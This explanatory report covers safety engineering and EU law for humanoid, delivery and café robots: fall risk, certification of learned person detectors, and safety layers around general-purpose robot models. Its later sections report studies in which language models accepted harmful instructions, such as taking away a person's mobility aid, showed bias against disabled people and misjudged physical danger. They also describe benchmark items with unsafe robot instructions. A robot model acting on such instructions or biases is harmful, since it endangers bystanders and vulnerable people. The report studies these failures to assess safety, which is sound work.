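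A humanoid robot can sit or kneel under power before switching off. A category 1 stop cuts power only after the machine has stopped. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors stay powered until the robot has stopped without falling over. Digit's onboard safety controller, rated PL d, can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. That rating doesn't measure how often the robot reaches the floor safely.

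Agility unveiled a new version, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 and intends it to work near people without barriers (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When the robot detects a person, it moves aside, stops or sits down. Tangermann describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but Agility does not appear to have published how often it fails on a wet floor or with a full crate, which buyers need to know.

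A humanoid also needs power to sit down, and its power supply may be what has failed. A backup needs to store little energy, since two seconds at one kilowatt is 2 kilojoules, less than a twentieth of what a phone battery holds. But it has to deliver that energy instantly, through wiring that the same fault hasn't damaged.

A robot the size of the G1, about 1.3 m and 35 kg, releases about 220 joules in a fall, compared with 584 for a larger robot, and the area it could fall on shrinks from 9 m² to 5 m². The physics is well established, and these reductions hold even if the software fails. But the top of the robot's head still hits the floor at 6.2 m/s. The crash simulations suggest that halving the mass would do little to protect a child's head, though it would help more if someone were trapped underneath.

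Padding should help the head more, as it did in those simulations. Prather and Keller also mention a low centre of gravity, airbags and overhead gantries. The airbag experiment they cite measured the impact on the falling robot, so it is not direct evidence that airbags would protect a person underneath.

If people's safety depends on the robot staying upright, its balance controller could have to meet a performance level, as other safety functions do. The IEEE group doubts that the existing scale fits. Performance levels are based on failures per hour, but a robot can fall with every component working, because of the floor, its load or someone bumping into it. Car makers have a separate standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, and the group thinks robotics needs something similar.

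Testing alone could hardly establish PL d, because it would require about three million hours without a dangerous fall. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to reach that total, and a major update to the walking software would restart the count.

A simpler monitor running beside the balance controller is more promising. It can track the capture point, the spot where the robot must put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, this point lies v × √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s and 0.9 m, that is 0.30 m. If the point moves towards the limit of the robot's stride, the monitor can make the robot sit down while it is still able to. Prather and Keller caution that most such measures describe only the present moment, and that a standard would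 also need measures that predict the next few steps.

The most dependable protection is to keep people out of reach of the fall. The IEEE group describes, for example, a keep-out zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. If a person comes close, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and takes no large steps. It could also hold a pose from which it would fall away from the person, but this does not work with a crowd.

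The detection zone has to extend beyond the robot's fall distance, because people keep walking while the robot reacts and sits down. If Digit needs 0.2 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time. Adding 1.7 m for the fall means the robot has to detect them 5.2 m away. That is feasible in a warehouse where someone walks past a few times an hour. In a shop, the robot would spend most of the day sitting on the floor and blocking the aisle, as stopped delivery robots have blocked sidewalks.

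The distance also protects people only if the robot detects them in time. A laser scanner near the ground can find legs 5 m away on an open floor, but shelves and crates hide people, and a person may approach from any side. Digit 5 detects people using cameras and AI software on an onboard Nvidia computer, so a learned component determines when the robot sits down.

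## European law on machine learning in safety functions

Digit 5's person detector is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), may require the maker of a robot like this to have an outside body assess that component before selling the robot in Europe. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive.

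The date looks firm. The EU left it unchanged when it amended the Regulation in July 2026, and an official Northern Ireland Assembly note on the amendment gives the same date. It is much less clear which learned components the rule covers.

### Which products need an independent body

Annex I of the Regulation lists products that pose a higher risk. The maker of a product in Part A of the list can't certify it alone. A notified body must examine the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or inspect the individual machine.

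Two entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, such as a person-detecting camera that a robot maker buys from a supplier. The other covers machines with such a system built in, like a delivery robot whose maker trained its own detector. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the learned system, not other parts such as the lid or battery.

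Part B, which includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", is less strict. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they also need a notified body, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

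A learned detector sold as a separate product probably needs a notified body under either Part A or Part B, because no harmonised machinery standard appears to cover learned detectors. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI and said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. For a detector built into a robot, only Part A could require a notified body, since Part B has no entry for built-in systems. If the detector doesn't count as "self-evolving", the robot's maker can apparently assess it alone.

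The phrase "ensuring safety functions" narrows Part A further. A learned component that reads traffic lights is covered only if reading them is a safety function, which the maker decides in its own risk assessment. A maker that classes the component as navigation would not need a notified body to assess it, even though a misread signal led to the injuries in Tallinn.

The Commission can revise the list using accident data from member states. It said at the 2026 meeting that this data mainly covers accidents at work. It had tried to add a database of other injuries, but the two datasets were incompatible. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would therefore probably not appear in the data.

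### What the Regulation requires of a learning machine

A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data for a year. For all machines, a log of the safety software versions installed after the sale must cover the previous five years.

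These records could settle disputes like the one in Tallinn, but the clause requires them only so that national authorities can check conformity on request. It gives an injured person no right to them. A year is also a short time to keep them. Trudy Perez was hurt in Tempe in September 2023, and the press reported her lawsuit in 2026.

Under one requirement, errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". This is very strict on paper, since no learned detector is free of errors. But where the state of the art can't achieve an objective, another clause requires the maker only to come as close to it as possible. Notified bodies will probably rely on that clause often.

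The Regulation protects anyone in the danger zone, including bystanders. But it requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to communicate its planned actions, such as which way it will turn, to operators but not to pedestrians.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Most learned detectors stop learning before they are sold. The maker trains a neural network on many labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it recognises people well enough. The maker then freezes the weights and installs the same copy on every robot. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model with frozen weights.

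Pierrick Balaire of the testing firm Intertek argues in an article on the Cristal Standards site (2025) that the category includes products that don't learn while in use. He thinks the lawmakers were concerned about behaviour that comes from training and is hard to predict, whenever the training took place. Very few products learn while in use, so excluding the rest would leave the category almost empty. Intertek would gain business from the broad reading, but the argument is reasonable.

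The wording somewhat supports the narrow reading. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In slides on that definition, Mücke and Hubert (2025) judged that YOLO, a widely used object detector, is not adaptive if it is trained once, offline. This need not matter under the AI Act, because "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Machinery Regulation has no "may", so a robot maker's lawyer could argue that such a detector falls outside Part A.

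Under the narrow reading, though, a company could retrain its detector every week in the laboratory and send each new version to all its robots without involving a notified body, while a robot that slightly adjusted its own camera settings on the street would need one. That result is odd, and the broad reading makes more sense for safety, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

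The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines, had official approval by 5 November 2026. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

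Manufacturers' associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling signed a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They wanted the two Part A entries postponed until at least 24 months after the guide had clarified their meaning, which would now be late 2028 at the earliest. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial for such machines. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations had dropped the AI part of their request by March 2026 without giving a reason.

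A maker with a frozen detector would be wise to assume that the law covers it. The assessment costs money, but withdrawing a fleet from several cities would cost far more if a court read the law broadly.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. As adopted, it counts an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation was one of those laws, so a robot maker could have faced two sets of rules and two assessments for the same detector.

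The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In principle the maker then needs only one assessment, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

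| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including the rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2027 | Original deadline for all of the AI Act's rules |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

Trade union officials Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani think this leaves workers' protection uncertain. Their *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows the driver why. By contrast, the web page *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

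The unions are right about the gap, but it is smaller than their example suggests. From January 2027, the maker of that forklift would need a notified body, at least on the broad reading of "self-evolving", and the system would have to record its safety decisions. The driver still couldn't demand the record. The rules on training data and incident reports will not apply for about 18 months. For sidewalk robots, the lack of incident reporting matters more, because injuries on sidewalks become known only haphazardly.

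Even after the Omnibus, the new requirements will apply only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted, that classification depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment. A frozen, built-in detector that falls outside Part A would therefore fall outside the new requirements too.

Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks against current technical standards and also to consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. Older certificates stay valid until they expire, but the Commission told its expert group that a product with a learned safety function may need a supplementary certificate for AI safety.

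### Three million hours without a miss

Suppose a company asks a notified body to approve a delivery robot that detects people with cameras and a frozen neural network, and makes a protective stop when the network finds someone in its path. The risk assessment requires performance level d (PL d), which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Here a dangerous failure means that the network misses a person in the robot's path.

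The most direct evidence would come from running the robots and counting the misses. If misses occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the company needs enough hours to push that probability down to 5%:

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is one per million hours, T is about three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running ten hours a day would take 300 days to accumulate that many. A single miss in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 474 days.

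The test would also reject many detectors that meet the limit. A detector whose true miss rate is half the limit would have only a 22% chance of getting through three million hours without a miss. To have a 75% chance of passing, a detector would need a miss rate about a tenth of the PL d limit.

Someone also has to notice when the network fails to detect a pedestrian. If the pedestrian steps aside, the log shows nothing unusual. The fleet would need a second way of detecting people, such as a laser scanner, and staff to check every case in which the two disagreed.

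### Why the calculation only indicates scale

The failure rates in ISO 13849-1 cover only random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out. These faults happen at about the same rate whether the robot is passing a school or a warehouse, and engineers can estimate that rate from data on similar parts.

A learned detector's misses are systematic. The network computes the same output every time it gets the same image, so if it misses a man in a grey coat against a grey wall, it will miss him again under the same conditions, on every robot that runs it. Its failure rate depends on how often such scenes occur. Comparing that rate with the limit for PL d shows how much evidence a company would need, but meeting the limit would not by itself qualify the detector for PL d.

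A network's accuracy on single images isn't enough to determine how often a robot will miss a person. Suppose the network recognises 99.9% of people in any one image, and five people an hour walk into the robot's path. If the robot relied on one image per person, it would miss someone every 200 hours on average, which is 5,000 times too often for PL d. But the camera takes several images a second. If misses in three successive images were independent, the robot would miss one person in a billion, which is better than even PL e requires. They aren't independent, because the person's coat and the wall behind it are the same in all three images. The true rate is somewhere between these extremes and has to be measured by testing.

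Safety engineers often build two channels so that if one fails, the other still protects people. DGUV Test, the testing arm of the German accident insurers, calls this single-fault safety. Two computers running the same network would protect against a broken chip but not against an error in the network, because both would fail to detect the same person.

DGUV Test also notes that, when it wrote, ISO 13849 and the related standards IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 contained no concrete requirements for using AI. An article in the insurers' magazine, DGUV Forum (2025), concludes that classical methods cannot deliver a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. These systems are deterministic at their core, but tiny changes in conditions can make them appear non-deterministic.

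### Retraining the model or moving to a new city

The three million hours are evidence only about the version of the model that was running, on the streets where it was used. Retraining changes the weights, often all of them, and a model that has learned to recognise people under umbrellas may have become worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. If the company retrains every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots collects only 300,000 hours with each version. With no misses, those hours show a miss rate below one per 100,000 hours, which would correspond to PL b at best.

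The company can run the new version on images from the old version's three million hours and compare the results. This quickly reveals people whom the old version found and the new one misses, but not mistakes in scenes that the fleet never recorded.

The Regulation only partly addresses retraining. It treats a "substantial modification" much like a new product, but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and most companies plan to retrain. A manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must still tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity, which very likely include new weights in a person detector.

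Moving to a new city can undermine the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose the network misses a small child on a sledge once in every 10,000 hours that a robot spends on snowy streets. In the first city, snow lies for 0.1% of operating hours, so the expected number of misses in three million hours is 0.3, and most likely there would be none. In the second city, snow lies for 10% of operating hours, and the rate from this cause alone is one miss per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit for PL d. A hundred robots there, each running ten hours a day, would miss a child on a sledge about every 100 days.

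The time of year can have the same effect as a move. A 300-day test that starts in Cologne on 1 March ends just after Christmas, so it misses the February carnival, when the streets are full of people dressed as animals.

### What the technical standards offer

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and its safety integrity level 2 allows the same failure rate as PL d. An informative annex accepts a record of failure-free operation as evidence about existing software, with much the same arithmetic as above. But this method assumes that future use will resemble the recorded use, and moving to a new city breaks that assumption. The standard was also written for software that people specify line by line, and nobody can completely specify what a person looks like.

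ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional properties and methods that would be sufficient. For Class III, nobody knows how to do that. A neural network that detects people in city streets is in Class II at best.

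The report also classifies systems by how they use AI, from those where the AI makes decisions within the safety function, as in the example above, to those where it is outside the safety function and can't affect it. The classification helps in deciding where to put a learned component, but nobody can certify a product against a technical report, because it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.

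The car industry is further ahead. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, then test and improve the system until the known dangerous scenarios and the estimated share of unknown ones are both acceptably small. For a delivery robot, the conditions would include lit advertisements behind traffic lights and toddlers crouching next to bags. The unknown share is hard to estimate because the only way to do it is to drive a long way and count the dangerous scenarios nobody had anticipated.

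ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, applies similar thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers how to set safety requirements for a learned component, choose and check its training data, and monitor it after release. The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The specification doesn't set a permissible miss rate, so two companies could follow it and accept detectors with very different miss rates.

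Both car standards formally apply only to road vehicles. A robot maker can use their methods, and a notified body might well welcome that, but conforming to the standards would not create a legal presumption that the robot meets the Machinery Regulation.

### Conventional sensors and simple monitors

A manufacturer can instead keep the learned component out of the safety function and leave the protective stop to a laser scanner. A scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, so testers can check it with dark cylinders about as thick as a leg. The learned software still chooses the route and speed, while the scanner, a simple controller and the brakes must meet the required performance level. Under the Machinery Regulation, such a robot should not need a notified body to assess its learned software.

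This only works if the learned component cannot cancel a stop. It may add stops, for instance when it detects a child running towards the path from the side. If it fails to do so, the robot is no more dangerous than one with only a scanner. But many companies want AI to make the robot stop or slow less often. A scanner can't tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so the robot stops or slows for both, and it would be faster if the network could overrule the scanner at lamp posts. A mistake by the network could then cause the robot to hit someone, and PL d applies to the network again.

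A scanner also misses anything outside the plane it sweeps. A learned detector can cover part of this gap, and it can be far less reliable than a detector working alone. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and, again, five people an hour walk into the robot's path. The scanner then misses someone every 2,000 hours. If the network misses only one in 1,000 of those people, the two together miss someone every two million hours, which is within the range for PL d.

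To show that, the company needs about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, with people reaching, bending or lying down in ways the scanner can't handle. A test team could do this in a few months. The weak point is again the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinds both, or the network is also bad at recognising people who are lying down, the pair performs much worse. At one miss in 20, it would miss someone every 40,000 hours, which corresponds to PL a.

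More advanced monitors check the learned software's plan before the robot carries it out. The monitor might calculate whether the robot could stop before the nearest obstacle at the planned speed, and brake if it couldn't. If the learned software commands 2 m/s in a space that allows only 1 m/s, the monitor limits the robot to 1 m/s. The monitor's rules fit on a few pages, and engineers can test them thoroughly or even prove them correct.

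A monitor can only enforce rules that its own sensors can check. Radar is well suited to checking "Don't leave the kerb while a vehicle is approaching". To follow the rule "Don't wait on the only ramp a wheelchair user can reach", the robot must recognise a ramp, notice the wheelchair and understand where its user wants to go. A good map may be enough to identify the ramp, but the other two tasks need learned software, and no simple monitor can check that software's output.

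Monitors also need a safe action to fall back on. A humanoid can stop safely only with its balance controller, which may itself be a trained network. Even a perfectly reliable monitor could then hand control to another learned component just when the robot needs to stop safely.

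## Robots run by general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose robot model is a large learned model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements for many tasks. Its maker can't list the possible mistakes in advance, because nobody can list all the tasks. The maker of a learned person detector can at least define what counts as a mistake, because the detector has only one task.

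### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a customer asks a humanoid in a café to bring a cup of tea to table four. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, splits such work between two models. A reasoning model interprets the request, plans steps such as "pick up the cup" and tracks progress. An action model carries out each step, typically in a loop:

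1. The robot sends the action model its latest camera images, the wording of the step and the current position of its joints.
2. The network runs these inputs through its weights.
3. The network outputs target positions for the joints, often for the next second or less.
4. Ordinary motor controllers move the joints towards the targets, and the loop starts again with new images.

Much of the training consists of copying people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trained on the recordings can then do it. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, which helps the robot with things the recordings don't contain. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes staff asking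 a two-armed robot to do tasks it hadn't done before, with objects it hadn't seen.

If a robot run by an action model keeps its elbow away from a customer, it probably does so because the people in its training recordings did. Nobody writes that rule into the model, and an engineer can't check for it by inspecting the weights.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

Risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts from the machine's stated intended use. The maker of the café robot could write "serves drinks and clears tables", but the model may also have the robot try to hold a baby if a parent asks. If the maker writes "general service tasks" instead, the risk assessment has to cover almost every hazard in a café or home.

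Under the standard, engineers then look for hazards largely by going through the machine's tasks. A robot that could do ten things, such as carrying and pouring, with 200 kinds of object in 50 kinds of place would present 100,000 combinations, even before accounting for the people around it. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 working years.

A robot's success at one task is also a poor predictor of its success at another. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own results for a humanoid with five-fingered hands, which succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

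Examiners also assume that a machine will keep behaving as it did in the test, but a robot run by a general-purpose AI model may not. Many action models start each movement from random numbers, so identical images can lead to different movements. Even without the random numbers, moving a cup two centimetres changes the image and may change the robot's grip. An examiner who sees the robot do a task correctly once therefore learns that it can do the task, but little about how reliably it will.

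A certificate covers a particular version, and general-purpose models make new versions easy to produce. According to Parada, a small model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the success rate on one such robot rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as training data per task increased. If café staff can record the examples themselves, they can change how the robot behaves without involving its maker. The reasoning model can also run as an online service, and its provider could replace it overnight.

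ISO 13482 lets designers deal with a robot's wrong decisions either by making them rarer or by limiting the harm they cause. To make them rarer, a designer has to know roughly what they are, which is difficult with a general-purpose model. Most proposals for these models therefore concentrate on limiting the harm.

### What these robots can do

Google DeepMind released its newest action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and put them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A reasoning model handled the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

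The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters because a small sample leaves the true success rate uncertain. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 86% to 99.5%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would be about 95% to 97%.

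The result is still impressive, since sorting loose parts is real factory work and the model is improving quickly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, while the rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to only 52%.

General language models can now control robots, although nobody built them for that purpose. How well they do depends on how the tester connects them to the robot. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. The blog post *Robot-Use Agents* adds that these models respond slowly, partly because of their thinking time and partly because of the internet connection. A pedestrian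 walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m during a two-second delay.

### Why 96% success is not a safety figure

A robot's success rate is the share of tasks it finishes, so it doesn't measure safety. A robot that puts every bracket in the right container scores 100%, even if its elbow hits a worker in the face on the way. Dropping a bracket in an empty bay counts as a failure, though it harms no one.

A robot that handles one bracket a minute with a 96% success rate would fail 2.4 times an hour. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the robot would stay within that limit only if fewer than one in 2.4 million of its failures were dangerous. Any attempts that succeeded but endangered someone would add to the rate of dangerous events.

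A better success rate can increase the risk. Gasgoo reports that the new model carries out tasks 20% to 30% faster than its predecessors. Part of that gain may come from shorter pauses rather than faster movement, but an arm that moves 30% faster has 69% more kinetic energy. Owners will also give a more capable robot more tasks and have it work closer to people.

### A certified layer around an uncertified model

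The main proposal is to certify a separate safety layer, on the premise that nobody can certify the model itself. The maker builds this layer from conventional sensors and simple monitors and puts it between the model and the motors. It limits the robot's speed and force and keeps it a minimum distance from people. The model can send any movement command, but the motors carry out only what the layer allows.

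Suppose the café robot's model commands its hand to move at 1.5 m/s just as a customer leans forward. A scanner detects the customer, and the safety layer, which measures the speed of the joints, holds the hand to 0.25 m/s. If the arm acts like a 5 kg mass, the factory formula predicts a force of about 83 newtons on an adult worker's chest at that speed. The limit is 280 newtons, which the hand would reach at about 0.84 m/s.

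This calculation doesn't depend on what the customer asked for or why the model chose the movement. It also remains valid after an update, because new weights don't change the layer. For collisions, the maker no longer has to collect millions of hours of evidence for each version of the model.

The essay *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* argues for designing robots around how they fail. It contrasts a robot that always fails safely with one that usually performs better but occasionally fails in a way that kills people. More training data makes the second robot's failures rarer but no less severe. The essay adds that nobody has yet built robots whose failures are always survivable, at scale and in uncontrolled environments.

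Sceptics can point to difficulties even with collisions. A walking humanoid falls when its motors stop, so part of the safety layer would have to keep it balanced. The layer also has to detect people, and if it uses a learned detector, the maker still has to certify a learned component. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the person detectors in social robots are more likely to miss children and women.

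The danger of contact also depends on what the robot is holding. A force of 5 newtons from a padded hand is a light touch, but through a knife tip of half a square millimetre it produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm², well above the highest limit for brief contact with a worker's hand. The layer's force sensors give the same reading in both cases. The maker could set the force limit for every object as low as a knife would require, but keeping knives out of the robot's reach is simpler.

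Google DeepMind also uses its reasoning model as a safeguard. According to Parada, the model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, which she calls a key requirement in the standards for collaborative robots. The standards also require such a stop to be reliable, and the reliability of a stop that depends on a large learned model is very hard to rate. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the model's average error as 0.96 seconds in identifying the moment something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A person walks about 1.5 m in that time. The model's stop is a useful addition to a scanner but should not replace it.

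### A gentle movement can be dangerous

Suppose a four-year-old at table four asks the robot for the tea. The robot walks over slowly, holds out the cup at 0.1 m/s and lets go once the child grips it. The child tips the cup. Tea at 70 °C can cause a deep burn in about a second, and a child's skin is thinner than an adult's.

The robot stayed within every limit on speed and force while offering hot tea to a small child. It came close to the child, as it must with anyone it hands something to. The danger was that a small child was being given a hot drink, which a safety layer that measures only speed, force and distance cannot detect.

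In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints on robots, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. They stress that these constraints are hard to list in full.

Some hazards can be handled with physical rules. A café robot could have a temperature sensor in its hand that stops it from releasing any drink above 50 °C, which would protect children but also leave adults with lukewarm tea. A better rule would be for the robot to put hot drinks on a high counter for an adult to collect, and never hand them to anyone. Designers can write such a rule because hot tea is an obvious hazard in a café. But if a toddler points at his grandmother's pills, no rule will stop the robot from handing them over unless someone has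 thought of that case in advance.

The other option is to rely on the model's judgement. The millions of texts it was trained on probably include the idea that children shouldn't hold hot coffee. Researchers have tried to measure how well models apply such knowledge.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their first benchmark, ASIMOV, to test whether an AI model can recognise undesirable instructions to a robot. They started with ordinary images that robots and people had recorded in homes and offices. One AI model proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the image. The first model then wrote possible instructions for the scene. In one example, a robot at a public recycling bin is instructed to ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish with its gripper.

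Other parts of the benchmark use hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The test portion contains 2,273 instructions in 310 situations, and people checked about half of the labels.

The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules at the start of the prompt. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with the human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people. It disagreed on about one instruction in six, but some of those disagreements were over matters of taste or science-fiction dilemmas, so the disagreement rate is not an injury rate.

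Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, also at Google DeepMind. It has three parts:

- In 319 written scenarios based on US emergency-department reports, the model names the most likely injury and its severity, then judges how a proposed action would change the risk. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.
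- In 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, the model also picks the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury.
- In 164 generated images, the model receives a physical limit, such as a maximum weight the robot can lift, and has to point only at objects that respect it.

Five people labelled each scenario and each video, and the researchers dropped those on which they disagreed too much. These were the results for the leading models of September 2025:

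| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury (text) | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether it would be severe (text) | 88.7% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk (text) | 74% correct at best |
| Judge severity after the action (text) | 66% correct at best |
| Pick the last moment to intervene, within half a second (video) | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
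| Point at objects against the stated limit (images) | 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did best at describing a danger and considerably worse at judging how an action would affect it, which is the skill a robot needs most. They also did worse with video than with text, and a robot in a café has to rely on its cameras. For GPT-5, the gap between text and video in recognising risks was 40%. Some of the smaller models, the kind that fit on a robot, did even worse. GPT-5 mini's accuracy in naming the injury was 20% lower than GPT-5's.

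The models may perform better or worse in use than they did on the benchmark. The researchers chose rare and awkward cases, so the error rate in an ordinary café should be lower. But they also removed cases that people found ambiguous, which are common in real cafés. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the scenarios and was also one of the models tested, although people supplied the answers.

Newer models would very likely score higher. Jindal and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason reduced its errors, and that extra training on physical limits produced models that beat all the leading ones. These improvements still fall far short of the reliability that machinery standards require. Even a 1% error rate, far lower than any model achieved in this benchmark, would mean a mistake about every 20 days in a café where a hot drink ends up within reach of a small child five times a day.

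### Taking away someone's crutches

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested several highly rated language models on decisions a robot might have to make around people, such as how close to stand, whom to rescue first and how to help at home. In one test, the models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". A robot that relied on such a label might keep its distance from a customer who needed help.

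In another part of the study, researchers gave the models instructions in ordinary language and checked whether the models would accept them. Every model failed, and the instructions that models accepted included taking away a person's mobility aid. The separate layer would allow a robot to do this slowly and with hardly any force while tidying a corridor, which could leave someone unable to reach the toilet.

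The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, which answered in text instead of moving a robot, so it is better evidence that those models lacked basic rules than that a current robot would take someone's crutches. Under its safety framework, a system that fails any evaluation counts as unsafe to deploy until its developers have found and fixed the cause. Supporters can point to aviation, which got safer by investigating the causes of each accident. A sceptic would reply that every learned model fails some test, so the rule would in effect ban robots that take open-ended instructions. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues suggest validating the robot only for a particular operational design domain if nobody can prove the general model safe, in which case the café robot would serve drinks and refuse everything else.

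Parada introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a 2026 extension of Google DeepMind's benchmarks that tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is probably the most valuable of these, because a robot that asks "Is this tea for the child?" doesn't need to know that hot tea can burn a child. But the robot will ask only if the model detects that something is unclear, so it won't ask when the model is confidently wrong. People may also misuse a robot on purpose. 凤凰网 reports that in a Google DeepMind test of resistance to deliberate misuse, the general model Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5%, against 82% for the reasoning model released in July.

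### Safety cases

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles. It requires the maker to produce a safety case, the structured argument that car makers also use for learned components. The maker must state its safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, cover a long list of topics and get an independent assessment of the result. The standard sets no maximum accident rate and prescribes no particular tests.

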